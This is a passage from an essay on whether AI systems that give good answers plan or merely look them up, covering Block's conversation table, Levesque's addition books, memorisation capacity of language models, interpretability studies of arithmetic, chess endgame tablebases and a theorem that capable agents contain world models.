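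The conversations have to be a random sample of the possible ones, though, and judges who keep to the usual topics sample only a small part of the range. Most tests of language models have the same weakness, because people write the questions and tend to write things similar to what other people have already written.

### Block's answers

The table's size doesn't undermine Block's original argument, which requires only a machine that can be described without contradiction. An opponent might then claim only that the link between intelligence and sensible replies is a law of psychology, which a merely conceivable machine couldn't refute. Block answers that such a large table would break laws of physics, not laws of psychology. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, people's minds might still follow the same psychological laws. Similarly, there could be a world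 with our psychology and enough room for the table, and the supposed law would be false there.

Block wasn't convinced that the table was physically impossible. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes storing the table might fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons might do the recording. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

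Block's more practical suggestion is to make the task easier. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also aim only to match real people, who misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. A hybrid machine with a fairly small number of trees and some tricks like ELIZA's might then do as well as most of us. Block admits that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he thinks they might postpone it long enough.

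The universe couldn't store a full table for long conversations. Shieber says that even if he had underestimated the universe's storage by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table could cover only about 800 words of conversation. But his calculation doesn't apply to the hybrid, which has no separate entry for each conversation. How well a hybrid could do is an empirical question.

A critic could also end the test at a random moment, so that the programmers wouldn't know how long a conversation to prepare for. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. Perhaps people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never lost interest, while the table couldn't. Block agrees, but says that anyone who argues this way is appealing to memory, motivation and the mechanisms of language, and is no longer defining intelligence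 by behaviour. He also imagines programmers who keep adding to the tapes during the conversation without hearing it. That machine could go on forever, and in his view it still wouldn't be intelligent.

Dennett's amendment builds the problem of size into the definition of intelligence by requiring that an intelligent system also avert an exponential explosion of search. Block poses a dilemma in response. If "avert" means postponing the explosion until the task is over, a table with enough tricks might count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, by methods whose computation never grows exponentially with the length of the task, people might not count, because our own methods may work only on tasks short enough for us to finish in time.

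Shieber thinks Dennett's amendment works if it limits storage instead of search. Following one path down Block's tree is easy, but the tree grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber's version therefore requires the system to reply sensibly without exponentially growing storage. Block had called Dennett's amendment ad hoc, but Shieber argues that a limit on storage is just a precise way of requiring that the system hasn't memorised its answers.

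The difference between exponential search and exponential storage matters for planning. A planner that compares every order of ten outings has to check 3,628,800 orders, and each further outing multiplies that number. But it needs to store only the order it is checking and the best one so far. A ban on exponential search would therefore rule out a clear case of planning, while a ban on exponential storage rules out the lookup table but not the planner.

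### Adding twenty numbers

Estimates for conversation will always be rough, because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* uses addition, which has exact answers. It responds to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. In Levesque's version, the man doesn't know how to add, and each message is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers.

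One book he might use has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on, twenty levels deep. The man follows the numbers to the right place and copies out the total, so he clearly isn't adding. But the book needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries to cover questions that fit on a single page. A book with only 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which Levesque considers the limit of what anyone can build, would have a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a random list.

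The other book is a pamphlet containing a table of the hundred sums of two single digits and instructions for using it. The man uses three look-ups to add a digit to a three-digit number. To total a column, he starts with whatever he carried over from the column to its right and adds the twenty digits one at a time. He works through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. After 600 look-ups he has the correct answer, and the method works for all 10<sup>200</sup> lists. Levesque says this man is adding, even if he has never heard of addition.

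Both books contain a table. Whatever the table's size, Levesque would say that the man is adding if he has to combine stored sums to get the answer. The man could use a table of the 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers and take the digits two at a time. He could even have a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and he would still have to combine those sums to add up a longer list. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and he read the answer off the device in one step, Levesque wouldn't call that adding.

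Levesque concludes that, with a full table ruled out, the only alternative is to split the numbers into parts, add the parts and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, however strange it looked. He also argues that if nobody can fake sums, an unrestricted conversation in Chinese must be even harder to fake.

His case against the full table is conclusive, but the rest of his argument is less secure. He describes a procedure that gets every list right, but a system that got most of them right might use shortcuts that nobody would call addition. Conversation is also more forgiving than arithmetic, because a vague reply is often acceptable.

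### What a network can store

A neural network also stores information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To find out how much they hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of text predictors with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity with random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by remembering them. A model that remembers a string gives it a high probability, so anyone with the model can encode the string in fewer bits. Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved. As they trained on more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

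Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in small networks trained to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. If the same rate holds for much larger models than they tested, a model with a trillion parameters can memorise 3.6 trillion bits. Even a table of the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers wouldn't fit, because it would have 10<sup>12</sup> entries of about 21 bits each.

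The table for the traveller's problem is tiny by comparison. Each of the 343 patterns of open days needs an entry of less than three bits, to record one of the six orders or that none works. The whole table takes about 1,000 bits, which 300 parameters could hold, so its size can't rule out that a language model is using it.

A week with seven outings looks more promising. Each place now has 127 possible combinations of open days, which makes 127<sup>7</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, patterns. An order for seven outings takes about 12 bits, so the table is around 1,800 times too large for a model with a trillion parameters. But the names of the places make no difference to the problem. A system that first sorted the places by their opening days would need only about 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> entries, which would take up less than half of the model's capacity. One simple trick has made an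 impossible table possible. (With ten outings over ten days, sorting would still leave more than 10<sup>23</sup> entries.)

### The argument from compression

These counts support a general argument against memorised answers.

1. A system has a finite store.
2. It could receive far more different inputs than the store could hold finished answers.
3. It answers nearly all of a large random sample of these inputs correctly, including inputs that were absent from its training data.
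4. So it would very probably answer most of the possible inputs correctly.
5. It can't have a separate stored answer for most of the inputs it would get right.
6. So it has some procedure that uses the same stored information to answer many different inputs.

The argument depends only on counting and sampling, and makes no assumption about how hard a problem is to compute.

McDermott describes a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that any program taking the Turing test be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world.

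Choi proposes a measure of intelligence based on compression, the logarithm of *N* divided by *C*. *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and *C* is the number of bits in a full description of the system. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. For the table of 100-word conversations, *N* is 10<sup>400</sup>, whose base-2 logarithm is about 1,300, and *C* is about 10<sup>403</sup> bits. The table therefore scores about 10<sup>−400</sup>, compared with 0.25 for a single logic gate.

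Choi cares most about how the score changes as the task grows. A table's score falls towards zero, because every new answer takes up more space. A short program for multiplication has a fixed length and works on numbers of any size, so its score rises without limit. Choi says such a system "knows" its domain. A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length falls in between, since longer numbers need a proportionally larger circuit. Choi denies that the circuit knows addition. This is odd, because the circuit carries digits just as the program does, and it shows that the measure doesn't describe what happens during a calculation.

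Compression isn't a test for planning either. Suppose that every place on the traveller's list is open from the first day of her trip until some last day, and that she visits one place a day. The earlier rule, which sends her each day to the open place whose last open day comes soonest, then works whenever any plan does. If a working plan visits a later-closing place before the one that closes soonest, she can swap the two and the plan will still work, because the later-closing place is still open on the day it moves to. The rule fits in a sentence and works for any number of outings, so it solves more problems than any table could hold and does extremely well on compression. Yet anyone who follows it looks only at today's options and never represents what would happen tomorrow.

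The argument from compression therefore rules out a full table but not the heuristics. It also allows any number of small tables, as long as something combines them. Levesque's pamphlet is a table of a hundred entries with instructions for combining them. In the sorted table of week-long trips, a single entry gives the answer to thousands of differently worded problems.

### Are language models lookup tables?

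In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) applies this kind of argument to language models and collects several descriptions of them that suggest a lookup table. The best known comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how they tend to combine. Yetman points out that this could describe the model's task, since every text predictor combines words using statistics, or its method, which would be to draw on a stored list of combinations.

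Yetman argues against the second reading on the grounds that networks succeed on inputs they haven't seen. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain 13 × 12. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on written moves from games of Othello, a board game, without telling it the rules. They then trained it again without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. Its moves were legal 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% at best for the original.

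In another experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples of colour names paired with the numeric codes that computers use for colours, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. The model might have memorised the standard codes in training, so they also rotated the whole system of colours, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between colours the same. The model scored 36% on this version.

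A defender of lookup tables can say that the matching is only approximate. Yetman describes a translator that sorts words by pairs of letters and has learned that "cat" is *chat* and "kitten" is *chaton*. Given "kitty", which wasn't in its training, it outputs *chaton* because "kitty" shares most of its letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that such a system represents features of its input and computes its answer from them, so it isn't an alternative to explaining the behavior by representations.

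That is a good reply to someone who denies that language models represent anything. It doesn't help much in deciding whether they plan, because a heuristic also responds to features of its input. The translator represents letter pairs, and the rule about last open days has to represent those days. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on the present position, so a network can find a legal move without considering what its opponent will do next. Experiments like these are evidence against the lookup table, but they don't show which of the remaining procedures a network uses.

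### What networks that add have learned

Addition is a good test of which procedures networks learn, because researchers know every correct answer and several ways to reach it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the unseen pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

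Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. It represents the angles by their sines and cosines and combines them using trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then scores each possible answer by how closely its angle matches the combined angle. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score almost as well. The network repeats this with five different spacings of the numbers around the circle and adds up the scores, and only the right answer scores well on all five.

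The network changed much more gradually on the inside than its answers did. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the sums. Over the next 8,000 it built up the trigonometric method while still relying partly on memory, and its answers to unseen pairs stayed poor. Then the memorised part faded, because the training procedure penalised large parameters, and the answers to unseen pairs became correct. Its answers to the training pairs were correct almost throughout, so testing it only on those pairs would not have shown whether it was remembering sums or calculating them, as Block said could happen.

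This network had room to memorise every sum, so a lack of storage didn't force it to generalise. All 12,769 sums take up less than 90,000 bits, and its roughly 200,000 parameters could hold them even at the lowest of the measured rates. Morris and colleagues' results are closer to what the compression argument suggests. On ordinary text, their models memorised until their capacity was full and only then began learning reusable patterns. A shortage of storage may push a network towards a general method, but a penalty on large parameters can also do so.

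Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined several of these models, including versions of Llama 3. Individual neurons responded to particular patterns in a problem, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raised the probability of the answers that fitted. One neuron might favour everything from 150 to 180, and another every number that ends in 8. Neither neuron can identify the answer alone, but enough such neurons together can single out 158. The researchers found neither a single procedure for arithmetic nor a simple store of answers. When they switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem, the models did much worse on that problem than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons.

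A table of all sums of two three-digit numbers would fit easily in a model with eight billion parameters, so the evidence against simple look-up came from the interventions, not the size of the table. The interventions also suggest that Levesque's choice between a full table and real addition is too narrow, because a collection of rough rules can get most sums right without systematically taking the numbers apart.

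Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, combines stored facts with estimation when it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, and has in effect stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model writes 95. The stored fact is also used outside textbook sums, and was active when the model had to predict the year of a journal article from its volume number.

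When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. People have often written that explanation down, so a text predictor can reproduce it whatever method it used. The same could happen with the traveller's itinerary. A model might find the right order by favouring places that are about to close and ruling out the days when they are shut. If the traveller then asked why she shouldn't see the castle first, its answer could mention the clash on Saturday, even though that clash had played no part in its choice.

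## Chess endings: a lookup table that plays perfectly

Chess players have a real lookup table of the kind Block imagined, called an endgame tablebase. It covers only positions with up to seven pieces on the board, counting the two kings. It stores the outcome of every such position, and a program that consults it makes no mistakes in these endings. Its builders published the method and the files, so we can know how it works without using a probe.

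Each entry records whether the player to move will win, lose or draw if both sides play perfectly. Most tables also record how long a win takes. To choose a move, the program lists its legal moves, looks up the position each would produce, and plays the one with the best result for its own side.

### Working backwards from checkmate

A game ends in checkmate when a king is under attack and no legal move can save it. To build the table for a given set of pieces, a program lists every possible position, with separate entries for White to move and Black to move. It marks the positions in which Black is already in checkmate, then applies two rules over and over.

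1. If White is to move and at least one move leads to a position marked as lost for Black, mark the position as a win for White.
2. If Black is to move and every legal move leads to a position marked as a win for White, mark the position as lost for Black.

The program stops when a round adds no new marks. It finds Black's wins in the same way, and whatever remains is a draw.

The ending of king and queen against king has about 40,000 positions, if mirror images count as one. Here are a few of the entries, with the board's columns lettered a to h and its rows numbered 1 to 8.

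| Round | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | Win (queen to b7) |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Win (queen to d7) |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Loss |
| 3 | d5 | h7 | c8 | White | Win (king to c6) |

In the fifth row, Black can move only to b8 or d8. The program has already marked both resulting positions as wins for White, so Black is lost. In the last row, White can reach that lost position by moving the king to c6, so White wins.

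A person would reason forwards: if the king goes to c6, Black has two moves, and the queen gives checkmate after either. The program reaches the same conclusion by working backwards from checkmate, and it does so for every position at once. This calculation is planning, because each entry in the table depends on what would follow from the available moves.

Before the program can build the table for an ending, it needs the tables for endings with fewer pieces, because a capture removes a piece. If the ending includes a pawn, the program also needs the tables for the pieces that the pawn can turn into when it reaches the far side of the board.

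### Seven pieces and part of eight

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece table in 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the work took five months, and one of Guo's two machines could run 384 threads at once. The table covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, because the outcomes are often predictable and so compress well. In the longest of these endings, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (517 by each player) before the winner makes a decisive capture.

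With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> positions, about ninety times as many as with seven. Nobody has a full table, but Lichess' *Op1* announced a partial one by Marc Bourzutschky. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither pawn can pass the other without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose outcome is already in the older table. Bourzutschky could therefore build this part without the rest. It takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) and holds about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> positions, which is only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but includes about half of those that come up in real games.

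In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy on a chess programming forum, announced a program that can in principle build the full set of 8-piece tables on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). It built the table for four knights against two rooks in 5 hours and 40 minutes, but that is one of the easier of the 2,520 tables required. De Man estimated that the full set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and didn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030. Urban Koistinen (2026) wrote in the same thread that he could afford to store it, but de Man thought a single machine would need "many decades" to compute it.

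A table plays perfectly only if the program that built it is correct, and the forum thread also reports two counts that disagree. For five knights against a queen, Bourzutschky had counted 99,652,226,474 winning positions for White with White to move. De Man's program found 459 fewer, although the two agreed on the number of legal positions.

### Who looked ahead?

The bigger tables contain wins that no person could have found. In *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, Silver (2022) shows a position that White wins with a 273-move king manoeuvre. The king takes 129 moves to walk around the pawns and down to the other end of the board, then walks all the way back, threatens checkmate and wins a bishop.

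The program that plays these moves has no representation of the walk, though anyone watching would assume that White had a very deep plan. On each turn, the program reads the entries for the positions one move away and picks one that is a step closer to the win.

Strictly speaking, that is look-ahead one move deep, since the program represents the position after each of its possible moves. If the builders stored the best move for each position instead of the outcome, the program would play equally well without representing any later position. All the look-ahead that found the 273-move win took place when Bourzutschky's program built the table.

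Silver also describes a position from a 1998 youth championship in which Black could have forced checkmate in 370 moves. Only one move kept the win. A strong chess engine, searching forwards with the help of a six-piece table, chose this move after a minute on a laptop, but rated Black's position as only slightly better. The eight-piece table gives the same move without any search because it already contains the forced win, which the engine had not found.

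The tablebase is a good test of arguments from novelty. Most of its positions are new to every human being, but the builder's program worked out each one individually and stored it as its own entry. Winning from a position no person has ever seen therefore doesn't show whether the machine planned the win during the game. A position with nine pieces would be new in a stronger sense, because the table has no entry for it.

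Block could credit his machine's programmers with a pun because one of them had thought of it, but nobody thought of the king's walk in the tablebase. De Man and Bourzutschky wrote general methods for finding wins, and those methods found wins that the two had never considered.

### McDermott's three rules

If a program can produce a table of chess endings, perhaps another could produce Block's table of conversations. McDermott builds a defence of the conversation machine on this idea, beginning with three ground rules.

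1. The table must be exhaustive.
2. It must not come from thinking beings who acted out all the conversations in advance.
3. We must leave open the possibility that a computer program could model everything about a human mind except conscious experience.

McDermott has to require an exhaustive table because Block suggested that a smaller table with some tricks might be enough. Suppose a judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A full table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer would be tempted to write one branch that stores whatever name the judge gives. McDermott forbids this because programmers who add enough of these devices are doing artificial intelligence research, and it is no longer obvious that the result is unintelligent. He also thinks the devices would hardly shrink such a large table.

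The ban on acting out the conversations rules out Block's own account of where the table came from. McDermott starts with an actor who takes the test over a wire while pretending to be Block's aunt, which is plainly cheating. Next he imagines a huge crowd of actors, each recording an answer to one remark the judge might make. When the judge speaks, the machine plays the matching recording. The actors then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded every possible conversation before the test begins. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he concludes that the finished table transmits their thoughts with a delay.

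The lack of a sharp boundary in this series doesn't show that its two ends are alike, any more than it shows that a man with a full head of hair is bald. At each stage the actors hear less of the conversation before they answer, and by the last stage they hear none of it. Block singled out this difference between his machine and a two-way radio. The dispute matters little for planning, though, because the actors did the planning and the machine does none, whether we call the recordings a transmission or a table.

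McDermott defends his third rule by pointing out that much of cognitive science assumes it. If no program could model a mind, then a program that passed the Turing test might well be unintelligent, but we could conclude that without Block's table.

### Turning a mind into a table

Now suppose that somebody has a program that models the aunt's mind. McDermott proves that another program could turn it into Block's table automatically.

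1. The model runs in a loop. It reads a remark, uses its stored beliefs to work out a reply, prints the reply, updates its beliefs and starts again. Since the test lasts an hour, it can go round the loop only a limited number of times.
2. The transforming program lists every remark that the judge could type first, and makes a copy of the rest of the model for each one.
3. Within a copy, the remark and the beliefs are known. The transforming program can therefore carry out the calculation at once and put the finished reply in its place. It also works out the updated beliefs.
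4. It repeats the last two steps for the next remark in every copy, and continues until no time would be left in the test.
5. It flattens the result into a single list that pairs each sequence of remarks with a reply. The beliefs no longer affect anything, so it can drop them.

If the model uses random numbers, the transforming program draws them in advance. Programmers call this kind of work partial evaluation. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a computer, do it on a small scale to make programs faster.

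The traveller's problem is small enough to do by hand. A planning program for her trip reads the opening days of the museum, the castle and the island, tries the six possible orders and prints the first that works. There are only 343 patterns of opening days, so a programmer can make a copy of the program for each pattern, run the search and replace it with its answer. For example, one copy prints "museum, island, castle" if the museum is open on Friday and Saturday, the ferry runs only on Saturday and the castle is open every day. Together, the copies form a new program that gives the same itineraries as the old one without trying any orders.

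McDermott asks at what point in such a series of changes the program stops being intelligent. Its abilities never change, and no single step seems to destroy a mind. He concludes that if the original model has mental states, so does the table. Building the table required no actors, because the steps that produced it are "perfectly mindless".

McDermott also tries to explain why people find this hard to accept. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the conversation machine to someone who can give square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott thinks this comparison imagines a clerk inside the machine and then faults the clerk for being ignorant. He thinks the person should be compared with the whole table. After the judge has set the machine three arithmetic problems, its state corresponds to the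 aunt remembering those problems, and it is never in a state that corresponds to her remembering that she looked something up.

His argument has some force for intelligence, which people ordinarily judge by abilities. For planning, we can say exactly where the loss occurs. Once the programmer replaces the search in the first of the 343 copies, the traveller's program looks up the answer to one pattern and plans for the other 342. Halfway through, it plans for about half of them, and at the end it plans for none. The transformations preserve what the program prints but not the method it uses to produce it, and planning is one such method.

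Compilers can also replace a calculation with a stored answer. If a programmer writes 60 × 24 × 365, the compiler may do the multiplication and keep only the result, 525,600. Most people would call the result the same program, though it no longer does that multiplication when it runs.

McDermott is more convincing when he warns against confusing a table with a description of a machine. Any predictable program that runs for a limited time has a tree that shows what it would do after each possible input. The tree doesn't show how the machine gets from one point to the next, which could be by following stored links or by working out each reply from structured beliefs. Similarly, someone could write down a table of a language model's outputs for every short request, but that wouldn't make the model a lookup table.

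### Echoes and accidents

Block would presumably reply that the table still only echoes another system's intelligence, as Jones echoed the grandmasters, though the other system is now a program instead of a team of writers. McDermott would answer that the table is the same program in an optimised form, so there is no other system.

Block's description seems to fit the tablebase better. One program builds the table by comparing moves by their consequences, and a separate program, often on a different computer, looks up the results. Block mentions that a person with a photographic memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting replies that philosophers had supplied. Similarly, a beginner who had memorised the seven-piece table could beat the world champion from any winning position in it without being able to plan two moves ahead.

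McDermott has more trouble with tables that arise by chance. He allows that one could exist, and compares it to Swampman, a philosopher's example of an exact copy of a real person produced by random events in a swamp. Almost all random tables would print gibberish, but if one passed the Turing test, McDermott asks, how could we dismiss the possibility that it was an optimised version of a mind?

But nobody optimised an accidental table from a program, so it deserves no credit if credit depends on where a table came from. If credit depends on what the table is like now, the transformations don't matter, and we are back with Block's question of whether looking up a reply is enough for intelligence. McDermott could say that the accidental table matches a program somebody might have written. However, that is true of every table with the right replies, so this answer would make behaviour decide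 whether something is intelligent, which is the view Block set out to refute. McDermott writes that "We are in behaviorist heaven" when the transformations have finished, so he seems fairly relaxed about this.

### Planning beforehand and planning on the spot

There are two separate questions to ask about a system that gives good plans. Did anything plan when people made the system, or before? Does the system plan when it answers? For the tablebase, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. For an exact copy produced by accident, both answers would be no. For a program that tries the traveller's six orders when she asks, the answer to the second question is yes, whatever the program's history.

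A system can also combine look-ahead with a lookup table. Chess engines search forwards from the current position and use the tablebase to judge the endings they might reach. A single move may then depend partly on look-ahead during the game and partly on look-ahead done years earlier, when the tablebase was built.

The difference shows when circumstances change after the planning is over. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions a win in 584 moves from the partial eight-piece table, which is possible only if the players ignore this rule. De Man built the seven-piece table to take the rule into account. A program that reads the eight-piece table can't adapt its moves to the rule, because the table doesn't record the reasoning behind its entries, so somebody would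 have to build the table again.

The traveller could try a similar test by adding that she wants to see the castle before the museum. The table of 343 patterns has no entry for this request, while a program that tries all six orders needs only one more check. A larger table could cover the request too, so the test is informative only if we have some idea of what the table contains.

### Training on other people's plans

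People who had thought ahead wrote many of the plans in a language model's training text, so in a loose sense the planning was done before training began, though not by the training procedure. The program that builds a tablebase compares each move with the alternatives, whereas the program that trains a text predictor only makes the next token more probable, without working out what any action would lead to. In this respect the model is closer to Block's machine, whose replies were written by people, than to the tablebase. Chess networks trained on an engine's evaluations fall in between, because a program did search to find each answer they learned from.

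People's plans are also less reliable than a tablebase's entries. The builder of a tablebase marks a position as lost only after checking every legal reply, but a traveller who posts an itinerary online may not have noticed that the museum was shut. A network that learns to predict such posts has to predict the mistakes as well as the good ideas.

The most important difference is coverage. A tablebase stores an answer for every position within its limits. De Man's table for four knights and two rooks even includes positions that no legal game could reach, such as one in which two knights give check at once. Training data cover only a tiny part of what people might ask. When a request falls outside them, the network has to do more than retrieve a stored answer.

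As with amortized planning in general, knowing where a language model's training data came from doesn't tell us how the model produces a plan. We can infer that a tablebase doesn't search during play because we know that the program only reads entries and that this is enough for every position, but neither condition holds for a language model.

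## A theorem that success at many goals requires a model of the world

Nobody wrote down the method a language model uses, as people did for the tablebase, so it would help if good performance alone could prove something about what is inside the model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate world model, meaning information for predicting how the environment changes when the agent acts.

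### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. In each state it chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. For example, if the agent tries to take the ferry from the harbour, the ferry sails to the island with probability 0.7, and otherwise the agent stays at the harbour. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, so it can always return to the harbour and try again.

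A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Which option the robot should try depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find the engineer.

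The agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each goal and everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate, *δ*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 must achieve it at least 0.96 × 80%, or 76.8%, of the time. The theorem covers any agent that stays within a failure rate of *δ* on every goal up to depth *n*, regardless of how it works or how it was trained.

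### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the agent has to try the ferry ten times, returning to the harbour after each attempt. It succeeds if it starts by turning left and the ferry sails at most *k* times, or if it starts by turning right and the ferry sails more than *k* times. The first move commits the agent to one result, and nothing it does afterwards can change the ferry's chance of sailing. A good agent therefore has to start with the move that goes with the more likely result.

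| *k* | Chance of at most *k* sailings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left when *k* reaches 7. By watching for the switch, someone who knew nothing about the ferry could estimate that it sails about seven times in ten. A worse agent's switch gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could choose wrongly when the two chances are fairly close, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

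The same bets work for every action in every state, so the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the whole environment approximately. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure finds the world model from a policy and its goals.

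### How accurate the model must be

If *p* is the true probability of some outcome and *p̂* is the estimate, then Theorem 1 guarantees that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

With a depth of 50 sub-goals, a failure rate of 0.04 and a true probability of 0.5, the top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the bottom is 49 × 0.96 = 47.04. The fraction is about 0.0106 and its square root is about 0.10, so the estimate must lie between about 0.40 and 0.60.

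Greater depth improves the estimate slowly, as a larger sample improves an opinion poll. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes a depth of about 5,000 sub-goals. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent fails at a rate of 0.9, the error can be as large as 0.32 at a depth of 50, but only 0.10 at a depth of 471.

The bound is weak for rare outcomes. If an event happens one time in a hundred, the bound at a depth of 50 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. But the bound is zero when the outcome is certain or impossible, because any agent with a failure rate below 1 must avoid a bet that it can't win.

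### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is useless at a depth of one, so Richens and colleagues examined agents that pursue only immediate results. Theorem 2 shows that even a perfect such agent does not need a world model. To reach the island at the next step, it only needs to know which action gives the best chance. If the ferry is better than swimming, it takes the ferry, whether the ferry sails nine times in ten or one time in ten.

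The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability of reaching the island, from 0 to 1. The agent may still have useful information about which actions are better, but a ranking of actions isn't enough to predict how often the ferry will sail.

### An experiment on agents that already had a model

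Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length, and then gave them goals of increasing depth. For the agents trained longest, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with the shallowest goals to 0.031 with the deepest. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still worked because a low average failure rate was enough in practice.

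According to the appendix on the experiments, each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk, stored the estimates as a model and planned with them. The recovery procedure had no access to this model, so it was a fair test of whether choices can reveal a model that an agent has. But the experiment included no agents trained without an explicit model, so it can't show that such agents would develop one. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *World Models in Pieces*, also with agents that planned with an explicit model.

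For example, the agents with the shortest training, a walk of 500 steps, tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times, so they had poor models. Going from the shallowest goals to the deepest reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Presumably the deeper goals gave a more exact reading of the agents' models, but much in those models was wrong.

### Random choices and hidden states

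The original theorem requires an agent that never acts at random and always knows its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move would win at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing about the ferry.

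Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states applies even if all the states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random after its first move will eventually reach the harbour and try the ferry as many times as the goal requires, even if it never knows where it is. It therefore needs to know the odds only for its first choice.

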